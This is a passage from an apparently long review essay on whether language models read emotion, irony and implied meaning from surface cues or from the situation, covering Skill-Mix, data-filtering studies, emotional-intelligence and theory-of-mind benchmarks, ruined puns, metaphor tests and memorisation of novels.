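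| Emotional situations without emotion words | Accuracy falls once the associated vocabulary goes too | Accuracy holds as long as the events imply the feeling | Other words may give the feeling away |
| Transfer to other languages and genres | Success only where similar cues occur | Success wherever the model can follow the events | The model may have learned the cues there as well |
| Training with selected material removed | The ability goes with the material | Some of the ability survives, learned from related text | The filter may miss some of the material |

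The third design is weaker than it looks. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested it with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which other words each word tends to appear near. Barenholtz represented a story by averaging the vectors of its words, which ignores their order, so the method could not keep track of a character.

A language model wrote the stories and was told never to name the emotion or use a synonym for it. On stories about new topics, the averages still gave the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Leaving out the emotion word does not remove the words that usually appear near it. A man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has just been left by his wife is obviously desperate, and words such as "arrest" often occur near "desperate" in other texts.

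Barenholtz points out that averaged vectors can't be used on scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost constant. He suggests looking at those scenarios for evidence about the model itself. This is a good reason to combine the designs. A minimal pair without emotion words, written after the model's training, rules out more explanations than any of the three precautions alone.

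Transfer tests also vary widely in difficulty. In another part of the study, Barenholtz tried to predict the coordinates of places from word vectors and from the internal activity of two language models. This worked fairly well for new places on familiar continents, but when Barenholtz held out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing the average coordinates. These results concern what a simple formula can extract from a model, not the model's own answers, but those answers could also hold up on similar cases and fail on more distant ones. Another hundred contemporary English short stories are like new places on a familiar continent. A harder test would use a genre or language in which people express bitterness quite differently.

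### Training without the relevant text

Researchers have used the fifth design, though mostly for grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes removing every sentence that contains a particular construction, training a model on the rest, and testing it on that construction. Even small models trained this way judged the missing constructions well, so memorising examples can't be the whole explanation. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) found that models also learned the pattern in phrases like "a beautiful five days" without seeing a single instance, helped by related constructions.

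In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each sentence in a Wikipedia corpus influenced a small model's grammatical judgements, to find out which sentences other than direct examples help. They tested the model on minimal pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the direct examples, removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, and retrained the model.

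Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the tests than the random ones did, but they were much more likely to share some of the relevant structure. So these models had learned something more abstract than which words go together. This is consistent with the surface claim, since grammar is a regularity of form, but not with a version that allows only copied phrases.

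Some abilities depend on training text about the subject itself. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering medical text out of the training data reduced models' medical ability, and that the effect grew with scale. This makes sense, because a drug's dose can't be worked out from text about other subjects. Knowledge of grief is probably easier to infer from other text than drug doses are, but harder than grammar. A model trained without any text about bereavement might infer a good deal from stories about homesickness and lost dogs, but it wouldn't know what people say at funerals.

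Nobody seems to have published a study that removes grief, or emotion in general, from a model's training data. One reason is that the material is hard to isolate. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) applies this method to grammatical rules that children supposedly can't learn from examples. Removing the direct evidence for one rule took out only 0.22% of the sentences, whereas feelings run through most fiction and a lot of ordinary conversation.

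The nearest project is *pretraining an llm without mentions of consciousness*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong. It estimates that computing for a model large enough to be informative would cost between $3 million and $30 million. A commenter who is already training smaller models for a similar project reports that filters that catch everything are difficult to build. Another points out that fiction is full of wondering, wanting and remembering, so a thorough filter would change the whole corpus, while a light one would leave the idea in. The second commenter recommends first removing an unrelated concept, such as love, to see how readily a model reconstructs a removed idea.

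If a model trained without any mention of bereavement still responded well to the piano message, that would count strongly against the surface claim. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a child who has never heard of death would miss the point too.

### Skill-Mix and the number of possible combinations

Researchers can ask a model for something so specific that its training corpus almost certainly doesn't contain it, which is easier than removing text from the corpus. For *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) collected 101 language skills, each with an entry or listing in Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics. They then picked k skills and one topic at random, and asked a model for a text about the topic, at most k − 1 sentences long, that showed all k skills.

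In one case, GPT-4 had to write about duelling and include a metaphor, self-serving bias, some everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is true of most members of a group). It wrote as a boastful duellist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and his victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". He reasons that he must be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and says only uneven ground could defeat him. GPT-4 exceeded the sentence limit by one, and corrected this when asked to check its answer.

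The idea came from *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023), which treats each piece of text as the product of a few randomly chosen skills, all of which a reader needs in order to understand it. The paper connects misunderstandings to a model's excess loss, the divergence in the formula given earlier. In one of its examples, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". People know that "they" means the councilmen. If a model gives each group a probability of 0.5, its uncertainty adds one bit of excess loss.

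Arora and Goyal rely on experiments in which making the model and its training data ten times larger cuts the excess loss roughly in half. They proved that, under their assumptions, competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast with this scaling as competence at single skills. N skills form about Nᵏ/k! combinations of k skills, so 10,000 skills form more than 400 trillion combinations of four, far more than any corpus could illustrate. A model that could handle even a tenth of them would have to handle many it had never encountered.

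Yu and colleagues turned this into a calculation. Let p_s be the share of sentences in the corpus that show an average skill, p_t the share that concern an average topic, and L the number of sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of training passages for one particular combination is

p_sᵏ × p_t × L

They used RedPajama, a public training dataset, to estimate that p_s was at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion, after removing the 17 most common skills. The table compares GPT-4's scores with the values this formula gives. A combination counts as a success if at least one of three attempts earned full marks. The stricter scoring leaves out the common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the text names.

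| Skills combined (k) | GPT-4, standard scoring | GPT-4, harsher scoring | Expected training passages per combination, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 66% | about 330 |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | 0.001 |

At k = 4, the corpus could contain several examples of every combination, so the calculation can't show that any success was new. At k = 5, the corpus could contain examples of at most 7% of combinations. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so at least two-fifths of its successes were on combinations absent from the corpus. At k = 6, nearly all its successes were. No other model tested in 2023 did nearly as well, and most failed at k = 3.

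The result for five skills is fragile because it depends on an estimate of the size of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published. If the corpus were twice as large as estimated, it could in principle have covered all of those successes. The result for six skills would hold even if the corpus were fifty times larger. Both results assume that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Writers who like metaphor may well also like irony and red herrings, which would make some combinations more common than the formula predicts.

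Grading is another weakness. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2 as graders and checked samples by hand. LLaMA-2 gave much higher grades than GPT-4, particularly to smaller models in its own family, and the GPT models showed a milder bias of the same kind. Human graders weren't clearly better, since the five language researchers who graded some of the answers differed from each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4's grade.

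Yu and colleagues say that a model has gone beyond a stochastic parrot if it correctly combines skills in ways that weren't in its training data. Success on their test, Skill-Mix, is strong evidence that models don't only copy stored answers, but Bender and colleagues never said that they did. It is weaker evidence against Bender and colleagues' claim that models combine linguistic forms without reference to meaning. A system could learn separate templates for a metaphor and a syllogism, fill in both with words about duelling, and put them side by side.

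Later work shows that combining skills is partly a skill in itself. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained a small version of LLaMA-2 on about 14,000 short texts written by GPT-4, each showing up to three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The test asked for combinations of other skills, including pragmatics and reasoning about other people's minds. Training raised the success rate for three at once from 4% to 37%, and the improvement remained when a model from a different company, Claude 3 Opus, did the grading.

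Results from 2026 are mixed on whether models can combine skills they learned separately. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) taught a small model two kinds of argument separately, and it could then use both in the same text without joint training. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found that small models which had mastered two tasks separately often couldn't do both in one go. After training on combinations of tasks, one model scored 90.4% on those combinations, but only 10.4% when the first task in the sequence was one the extra training had left out. Mastering each part of a task evidently doesn't guarantee mastering the whole, so a model that can define irony and recognise resentment might still miss a resentful "thank you".

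### A hundred pairs of stories

A better test of whether a model follows feelings would make the right answer depend on the situation while keeping the words as similar as possible. Here is a very short example:

> Daniel's father had left him a watch. In March, Daniel pawned it without telling Ruth. On Sunday, Ruth put the watch beside Daniel's plate. "Thank you," he said.

In the first version, Ruth has found out that Daniel pawned the watch and has bought it back, so he is grateful. In the other version, the second sentence is "In March, Ruth pawned it without telling Daniel." She is then returning something she took from him, and his "thank you" is bitter. The two versions contain exactly the same words, so their averaged word vectors would be identical.

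The full test would have 100 such pairs, with longer stories. The two stories in each pair share a closing scene but differ in one earlier fact, which determines whether a character's thanks are sincere or bitter. The stories are new and unpublished before the test. The model gets one story at a time, in a fresh conversation, and chooses between "sincere" and "bitter". A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right.

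The scoring does most of the work. A system that ignores the changed fact and always answers "sincere" would get half the individual stories right, which looks respectable, but its score on pairs would be 0. A system that guesses each answer independently has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of getting a pair right, so it averages 25 pairs, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

A system that guesses does worse if it favours one answer. If it guesses "sincere" 80% of the time, its chance of getting both items in a pair right falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

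Arora and Goyal note in a footnote that multiple-choice questions are bad at testing irony because one of the options explains the joke. Paired scoring also deals with this problem. Here the word "bitter" hints that the thanks might not be sincere, but the hint is the same for both versions, so it can't help a system tell them apart.

The stories would still need careful writing. If the bitter version always contained an unkind act and the sincere version a kind one, a system could score well by noticing words such as "stole". So some pairs should reverse the pattern. A woman thanks the neighbour who kicked in her door, and she means it if he had smelled gas but not if he had lost his temper. Some extra pairs should change a fact that doesn't matter, such as the month, to check that the answer stays the same. Several people should read every story beforehand, and the researchers should drop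 any pair on which they disagree. (Daniel might, after all, be so relieved to have the watch back that he forgives Ruth.)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right. Guessing would get about 25, and 80 is nearly 13 standard deviations above that, so luck can't explain the score. Stored answers can't explain it either, if the stories are new. The changed fact must have affected the model's answers, usually in the right direction. If the model followed the situation in some pairs and guessed in the rest, it followed about 73, because 73 plus a quarter of the remaining 27 is roughly 80. With only 100 pairs, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

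A score of 80 would make the surface claim hard to maintain for stories of this kind. Its defenders would have to find a pattern in the wording that distinguishes Daniel pawning the watch from Ruth pawning it, and that also works for the gas leak and the other pairs. The more situations the pattern covered, the more it would resemble a model of who did what to whom.

The score wouldn't show how the model represents Daniel, whether it could keep track of his resentment through a whole novel, or whether it reads as people do. The 20 failures might all involve the same misunderstanding, for instance about families where people say thank you only when they're angry, so researchers should read the failures as well as count them. A low score would also need careful interpretation, because a model might follow the story and still answer "sincere" every time if post-training had taught it to assume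 people mean well.

### Intent and feeling

Even a score of 100 wouldn't count against the intent claim. Bender and colleagues' criterion, accountability, doesn't depend on how well a model answers. The implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require depend partly on what happens inside the model, and a test score measures only behaviour. Also, the questions about the paired stories concern Daniel's intention, not the model's.

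The test can't show whether a model feels anything either. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, explains why in terms that recall Block. To test a theory of consciousness, researchers compare what it predicts from a system's inner workings with what they infer from the system's behaviour. Suppose they replace the system with a lookup table that gives the same answers. Their inference stays the same, but a theory based on inner workings will now make a different prediction, so it will be wrong about one of the two systems. A theory based only on behaviour avoids this problem, but its predictions can never disagree with what researchers infer from behaviour, so no experiment could refute it.

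Hoel then concludes that current language models aren't conscious, partly because they are much closer than brains to being replaceable by such a table. That inference is doubtful, since something can be true even if no theory of it is testable. But the argument about behaviour doesn't depend on that inference. Two systems could both score 80 even if one felt something for Daniel and the other felt nothing.

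Asking a model whether it is conscious doesn't help much. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) argues that models can describe themselves as conscious simply because the concept is in their training data. It suggests studying WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, but concedes that it can't be prompted or write new text. The LessWrong proposal would instead use a model that can talk. If such a model came up with the idea of an inner life on its own, we would know that it hadn't copied the idea from explicit discussions of consciousness. It might still have inferred the idea from the way people write about wanting and remembering, much as a model can learn a grammatical construction from related ones.

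## Tests of reading emotion and implied meaning

Researchers began by giving language models the tests psychologists already used to measure how well people read emotions, irony and hints. Models often score higher than people. But most of the older tests were designed for people who had never read the test or a textbook about it, so a high score counts against the surface claim only where the model couldn't have answered the items from cues or memory.

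### Emotional-intelligence tests

For *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five standard emotional intelligence tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying, and the test-taker, who has a meeting in ten minutes, chooses what to do.

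| What the test asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective response to an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| What somebody feels, or what caused a feeling | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions a longer description shows | 85% | 67% |
| What you would think when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| What you would do about somebody else's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81% and people 56%. The human scores came from the studies that first validated the tests, mostly on students.

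Part of the gap comes from the questions. The fourth test asks people to pick the two thoughts, out of four, that they would have. Two are constructive, such as remembering a client's praise, and two are not, such as deciding that the boss is always unfair. Each constructive choice earns half a point, so random picks would average 50%, and people's 56% is barely better. People who admit to brooding lose marks. A model can do well by using a surface cue and choosing whatever sounds most like a counsellor's advice.

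Memorization could also have helped the models, since the full item lists for the first three tests are online. But copyright prevented Schlegel and colleagues from printing the items of the fourth test, and the models' lead was larger on that test than on any of the other three. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, with answers. Raters found no highly similar original for 88% of the new scenarios. When 467 people took both versions, they averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones, but their scores on some individual tests differed greatly between versions. They got 93% on ChatGPT's version of the first test, against 69% on the original, and 47% on its version of the third, against 68%. Writing a situation that makes people infer a particular feeling is harder than picking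 "relief" from a list. Still, ChatGPT had the original items as examples, and Schlegel and colleagues had told it the right answers to those it got wrong.

### Same outcome, different feeling

Minimal pairs make a stricter test, and *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) came close to using them. In one of its stories, Amy is applying to college. She wants to go to the local state college in half the versions and to a private one in the other half. One college accepts her and the other rejects her, and which one accepts her also varies.

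Every version mentions an acceptance, a rejection and both colleges. The two statements of what Amy wants contain the same words in a different order, and so do the two outcomes, so averaged word vectors would not distinguish the versions. Amy is pleased if the outcome matches her wish, so a rule that uses only the wish or only the outcome will be right half the time.

Gandhi and colleagues also varied whether Amy thought she could influence the decision. According to appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people evaluate events, a good outcome makes her joyful if she felt in control and grateful if she didn't. A bad outcome makes her frustrated or disappointed. Ten other background stories varied whether an outcome was safe and whether the character expected it. A language model wrote the parts of the stories but didn't have to work out what the characters felt.

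This produced 1,280 questions, half of them with a picture of the character's face. About 20 of the 567 participants answered each question, and the answer most of them chose counted as correct. The table gives some results for text alone. The human figure is how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| What the reader had to infer | Guessing | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
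| Which emotion the character feels | 25% | 62% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 64% |
| What the character wanted | 50% | 89% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 86% |
| Whether the character felt in control | 50% | 87% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 73% |
| Whether the character felt safe | 50% | 61% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 70% |

The result for emotions is weaker than it looks, because a model could score about 50% by working out that Amy got what she wanted and then guessing between "joyful" and "grateful". The result for what the character wanted is much stronger. If Amy is joyful and the state college accepted her, she wanted the state college, but neither fact shows this alone. A model that used only one of these facts would score about 50%, so GPT-4 must usually have combined them.

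Claude did this well only when Gandhi and colleagues told it to reason step by step before answering, and it scored 71% without that instruction. Pictures didn't always help. On the stories about goals and control, Claude's accuracy at working out what had happened fell from 87% to 73% when it also saw the character's face.

Gandhi and colleagues let people decide the right answers. In the stories about safety and expectation, people agreed with one another's choice of emotion 69% of the time, but with appraisal theory's answer only 41%. Schlegel and colleagues' tests take their right answers from experts and theories, including appraisal theory, so some of the models' lead on those tests may come from knowing what psychologists say about emotions, which isn't always what ordinary readers think.

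### Feelings that people hide

In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguished feelings that people show from feelings they conceal. They gave nine models from 2025 a test of 480 expert-written items, each in Chinese and English.

| Model | Shown, Chinese | Hidden, Chinese | Shown, English | Hidden, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 58% | 60% | 32% |
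| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 57% | 60% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 48% | 57% | 33% |

All nine models did worse on hidden emotions. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it. The colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models said the colleague felt aggrieved, but the official answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues found that models often mistook restrained resistance for hurt.

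This is the kind of mistake the surface claim predicts, since criticism and hurt often occur together in text. But the junior colleague could easily be both aggrieved and dissatisfied, and these scores measure agreement with an answer key, not with readers. The English scores are especially hard to interpret. GPT-5 comes from a company that works mainly in English, yet its score on hidden emotions was 26 points lower in English than in Chinese. Differences between the English and Chinese items or answers may have caused some of that gap.

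A clearer example of a surface cue comes from the items about recognising a psychological crisis. One user complained about stress at work but said they were looking forward to a holiday. Several models still rated the person as at elevated risk, apparently because of isolated negative phrases. A model that had put the two statements together would have been less worried. (Developers may also prefer a model that errs in this direction, because missing a real crisis is much worse.)

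Lv and colleagues also found that naming a feeling and responding to it well are separate abilities. GPT-5 had the second-highest average on the recognition and reasoning items in both languages, but ranked last of the nine models in Chinese conversation.

A passage can also hide a feeling by leaving out the emotion words, although Barenholtz showed that the remaining words still reveal much of it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) took measurements inside six small models as they read such passages. The measurements distinguished emotional passages from neutral ones perfectly, but identified the particular emotion slightly less well than when the text contained emotion words.

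### Rating words without a body

If models learned about feelings only from text, they might lack whatever people learn from having bodies. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues looked for this gap by asking models to rate thousands of single words on scales that psychologists use with people, such as how pleasant a word is, how strongly people experience the thing it names by smell, or how much they use their hands with it.

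The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, including emotional scales such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. They were less similar on scales for the senses and least similar on those for movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on scales related to vision. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, think such comparisons can help distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn by seeing, touching and moving.

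This suggests that Bender and Koller's octopus would learn "grief" more easily over the cable than "coconut". People often write about whether things are pleasant or upsetting, but seldom about which muscles they use to open a jar. The result counts against the idea that emotion words are the hardest for a system without a body. It doesn't show that the models know what grief feels like, because rating "grief" as unpleasant requires only knowing how people regard it.

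The models' weakness on bodily scales may not be permanent. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu, Conde and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's other ratings. The models may therefore have learned more about the body from text than their first answers showed, although the added ratings were reports of human experience.

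### Irony, hints and faux pas

Ratings of single words can't show whether a model notices when somebody means the opposite of what they say. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested seven kinds of implied meaning, with 20 to 40 items for each. In one item, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The possible interpretations are that he doesn't want to listen to them arguing, that he enjoys it, that he likes the air conditioning, and that he has remembered his wife's birthday.

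The wrong options help show why a system made an error. A system that matched associated words might choose the air conditioning, whereas one that knew only word definitions and grammar would choose the literal reading. Hu and colleagues compared seven models with 374 people. The three smallest models were no better than chance. The best, including an early GPT-3.5 model, approached human accuracy on some kinds of item, and their errors tended to be literal readings. They did worst on humour, irony and remarks that break the ordinary rules of conversation, such as answering a question about a man with praise for the coffee.

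Hu and colleagues then removed the stories and kept only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell most for irony, both for the models and for 30 people who took the same version. This is expected, because "it is so pleasant here" is ironic only if the reader knows about the fighting in the story. The drop also shows that the answer options alone didn't reveal the correct answers to the irony items.

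In another control, which was less favourable to the models, Hu and colleagues shuffled each story's sentences in one version and all its words in another. The best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, though not on metaphor. A story with its words in random order still contains "children" and "fighting", but it's no longer clear who did what. So for many items, a model could answer correctly from the story's vocabulary without following the events. Hu and colleagues didn't test people on the shuffled stories, and a patient person might answer some of the questions correctly too.

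*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports tests run in 2023 on the next generation of models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people think, want and feel. The irony items weren't publicly available, and the researchers wrote new items with the same logic for the published tests. They gave each test to about 50 people and ran it in 15 separate chats with each model.

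GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony and explaining hints. The irony test included sincere remarks as controls, so a model couldn't score well by calling everything ironic. GPT-4 did about as well on new hints as on published ones, so memorization is unlikely to explain its result. GPT-3.5 matched people on hints but did worse than them on irony, and Llama 2 did worse than people on both.

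The results were stranger on the faux pas test, where GPT-4 did worse than people and Llama 2 did better than people, with a perfect score in all but one chat. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Test-takers have to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer is no, since she presumably wouldn't have insulted them if she had known.

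Strachan and colleagues found that both scores were misleading. GPT-4 identified that Jill would be hurt, but usually answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. They suggest that training to avoid unsupported statements had made it less likely to commit to an answer.

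To check whether the models were using the details of the story, researchers wrote six new stories in three versions each. In one version, the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know the relevant fact. In another, it suggested that the speaker did know, and in the neutral version it suggested neither. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as did those of 900 people. GPT-4 answered that it was unsure in 42 of 90 neutral cases, whereas people did so in 28 of 303. Llama 2 gave much the same answers whether the speaker seemed to know or the story left it open, and it always said that somebody had made an offensive remark. Its apparent success on the original test had come largely from assuming that the speaker didn't know, which was correct for every story in that test.

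These results count against a simple surface explanation of GPT-4's answers. They also show why a single score isn't enough, since the model that made better use of the stories scored lower on the original faux pas test.

### A see-through bag of popcorn

The best-known evidence that models rely on surface cues comes from a small change to another theory-of-mind test. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) responded to Michal Kosinski's report that GPT-3.5 could attribute false beliefs to people about as well as a nine-year-old. In one of Kosinski's stories, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag.

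Ullman changed the bag to one made of transparent plastic. Sam again finds it and reads the label.

- The answer from the surface cue is "chocolate". In the usual version of this test, a character who reads a misleading label believes it.
- The answer from the situation is "popcorn". Sam can see the popcorn through the plastic, so the label shouldn't fool her.

GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%. But the plastic did affect its answer to another prompt. When Ullman had it complete a sentence saying that Sam was delighted to find the bag because she loved eating something, it gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. In an earlier version of that prompt, an accidental double space had been enough to change the answer to "chocolate". A reader with a settled idea of what Sam could see wouldn't change their answer because of an extra space.

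Ullman made similar changes to the rest of Kosinski's material, including a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box.

| Change to the story | What the character should believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sam can't read | Nothing, from the label | 98% (chocolate) |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | Popcorn | 97% (chocolate) |
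| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% (chocolate) |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The cat is in its new place | 94% (old place) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The cat is in its new place | 97% (old place) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in its new place | 99% (old place) |

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a good average score. If a machine can answer 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a times table rather than learned to multiply. The argument is convincing for GPT-3.5 because its wrong answers are consistently the right answers to the original stories.

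Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story one step at a time to find where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that somebody who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This error concerns transparent materials more than minds, but a model that makes it will still give the wrong answer about what Sam believes.

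Ullman assumed that the changes wouldn't trouble anybody with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this on 757 people, who failed on half of the altered versions. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also did poorly. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether people and models had followed the familiar script or had overlooked physical details such as transparency. Readers may also have a more sensible reason for failing, because they expect a story to mention things that matter, and a sentence about Sam reading the label suggests that she relied on it. Failure on these stories therefore can't by itself show that a reader has no idea of other people's beliefs, since by that standard most people would sometimes seem to have none.

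*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a similar pattern in GPT-4, which passed a standard false-belief test but failed some reworded versions. It adds that the published tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. All these models are several generations old, so their errors don't show that current models would make the same ones. Testing current models on the same stories wouldn't settle the question either, because Ullman's alterations, such as the transparent bag, have been public since 2023 and may be in their training data. Researchers would need to write new alterations and test them on people first.

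### Ruined puns

Puns can also test whether a model notices that a familiar pattern no longer works. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) started with puns such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", where "dragon" sounds like "drag on". They then replaced the word that carried the joke, so "dragon" became "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". They made 800 ruined puns from 200 real ones and asked seven models whether each sentence contained a pun.

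The best model overall, GPT-4o, correctly rejected only 33% of the versions with a similar-sounding replacement, such as "brag gone". Its best result for any kind of replacement was 59%. All the models rejected about 80% or more of randomly generated sentences, so GPT-4o wasn't calling everything a pun.

Puns also follow recognisable patterns, as in "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". In the standard test set, 171 of the 173 examples that used one of six common patterns were puns, so a system could label them correctly from the pattern alone. Zangari and Marcuzzo built a new set in which half the sentences used such a pattern without a pun. When GPT-4o labelled a sentence a pun, it was right 80% of the time, down from 98% on the standard set. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, was right only about 70% of the time.

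The models' explanations were often as bad as their answers. Five native English speakers examined 80 mistakes from each of three models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80, the context didn't support one of the meanings the model proposed, and in 50 the model proposed two words that weren't similar enough to make a pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect post-training contributes by making models too likely to agree that there is a joke.

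This is strong evidence that models from 2024 and early 2025 relied on surface cues, but puns are a special case because they depend on sound, and a model that reads text as tokens has no direct access to pronunciation. A model could miss a pun for this reason and still understand why somebody made a joke at a funeral. The comparison with humans is also incomplete, since the five speakers judged the models' explanations but didn't take the test. Some people who know the dragon joke would probably recognise it behind "brag gone" and call it a pun anyway.

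### Metaphors and shared words

Models have less trouble with everyday metaphors, which don't depend on sound. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, argue that this success comes more from surface features than from understanding. They gave seven open models pairs of sentences from five datasets and asked whether the second followed from the first. For instance, saying that somebody *devoured* a book implies that they read it eagerly, but not that they ate it.

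Another model then rewrote the metaphorical sentences in literal language. When they reasoned before answering, all seven models averaged slightly higher on the metaphors than on the literal versions, which suggests that metaphor was not the main difficulty. The largest Qwen model scored 92% on the metaphors and 86% on the literal versions.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute this mainly to sentence length and shared words. Most of the datasets paired a metaphorical sentence with a literal version that replaced only the metaphor, so the two shared nearly all their other words. A full rewrite removes much of that overlap. The largest Qwen model's results fit this explanation. It scored more than seven points higher on the metaphorical versions in one dataset built by replacement, but less than two points higher in the only dataset of naturally written text. But the rewriting could also have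 damaged some sentences, which would lower the scores for a different reason.

In one of the five datasets, shared words are a poor guide to the right answer. It pairs sentences that begin identically and end in metaphors with opposite meanings, and offers the same two interpretations for both. An invented example would be "Her promise was a rock" and "Her promise was a soap bubble", where the choice is whether or not the promise can be relied on. Neither interpretation shares more words with one metaphor than with the other. The larger Llama model scored 89% on this dataset, where guessing would score about 50%. The smaller one scored 76%. When the sentences were literal, the smaller model improved to 82%, while the larger one did slightly worse. So the metaphors themselves seem to have been difficult for the smaller model, but mostly not for the larger one. Shared words can explain some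 of the high scores on the other datasets, but they don't explain how a model chooses the right interpretation in this one.

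## Tests of reading fiction and poetry

Fiction is a harder test than a single metaphor because a feeling in a story can depend on something that happened many pages earlier. But models can also pass it more easily from memory, because their training data include many well-known novels and essays about them.

### How much of a book a model remembers

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested what ChatGPT and GPT-4 knew of 571 works of English-language fiction. They took 100 short passages from each book, removed the one name in each passage, and asked the models to supply it. The passages gave almost no clue to the missing name. One of the researchers took the test and got every answer wrong, and always answering "Mary" would have scored 0.6%. GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% of those from the first Harry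 Potter novel and 62% of those from *Pride and Prejudice*. It averaged 24% on novels published before 1923, but only 3% on later bestsellers and 2% on fiction from outside the United States and Britain.

Memory helped GPT-4 most with facts about a book. Given a 250-word passage, it guessed the year of publication with an average error of 0.6 years for the 10% of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the 10% it knew least. Chang and colleagues also asked it how much time passes in a passage, which depends on the passage itself. Its estimates correlated about equally well with human ones for the 20% of books it knew best (0.47) and the 20% it knew least (0.46). Interpretation falls somewhere between these two kinds of question, because a reader can infer what Varya feels from the luggage scene but can also find it explained in published criticism.

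Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models to see how much of the exact wording of 200 books they had memorised. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely, but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection that contained both books.

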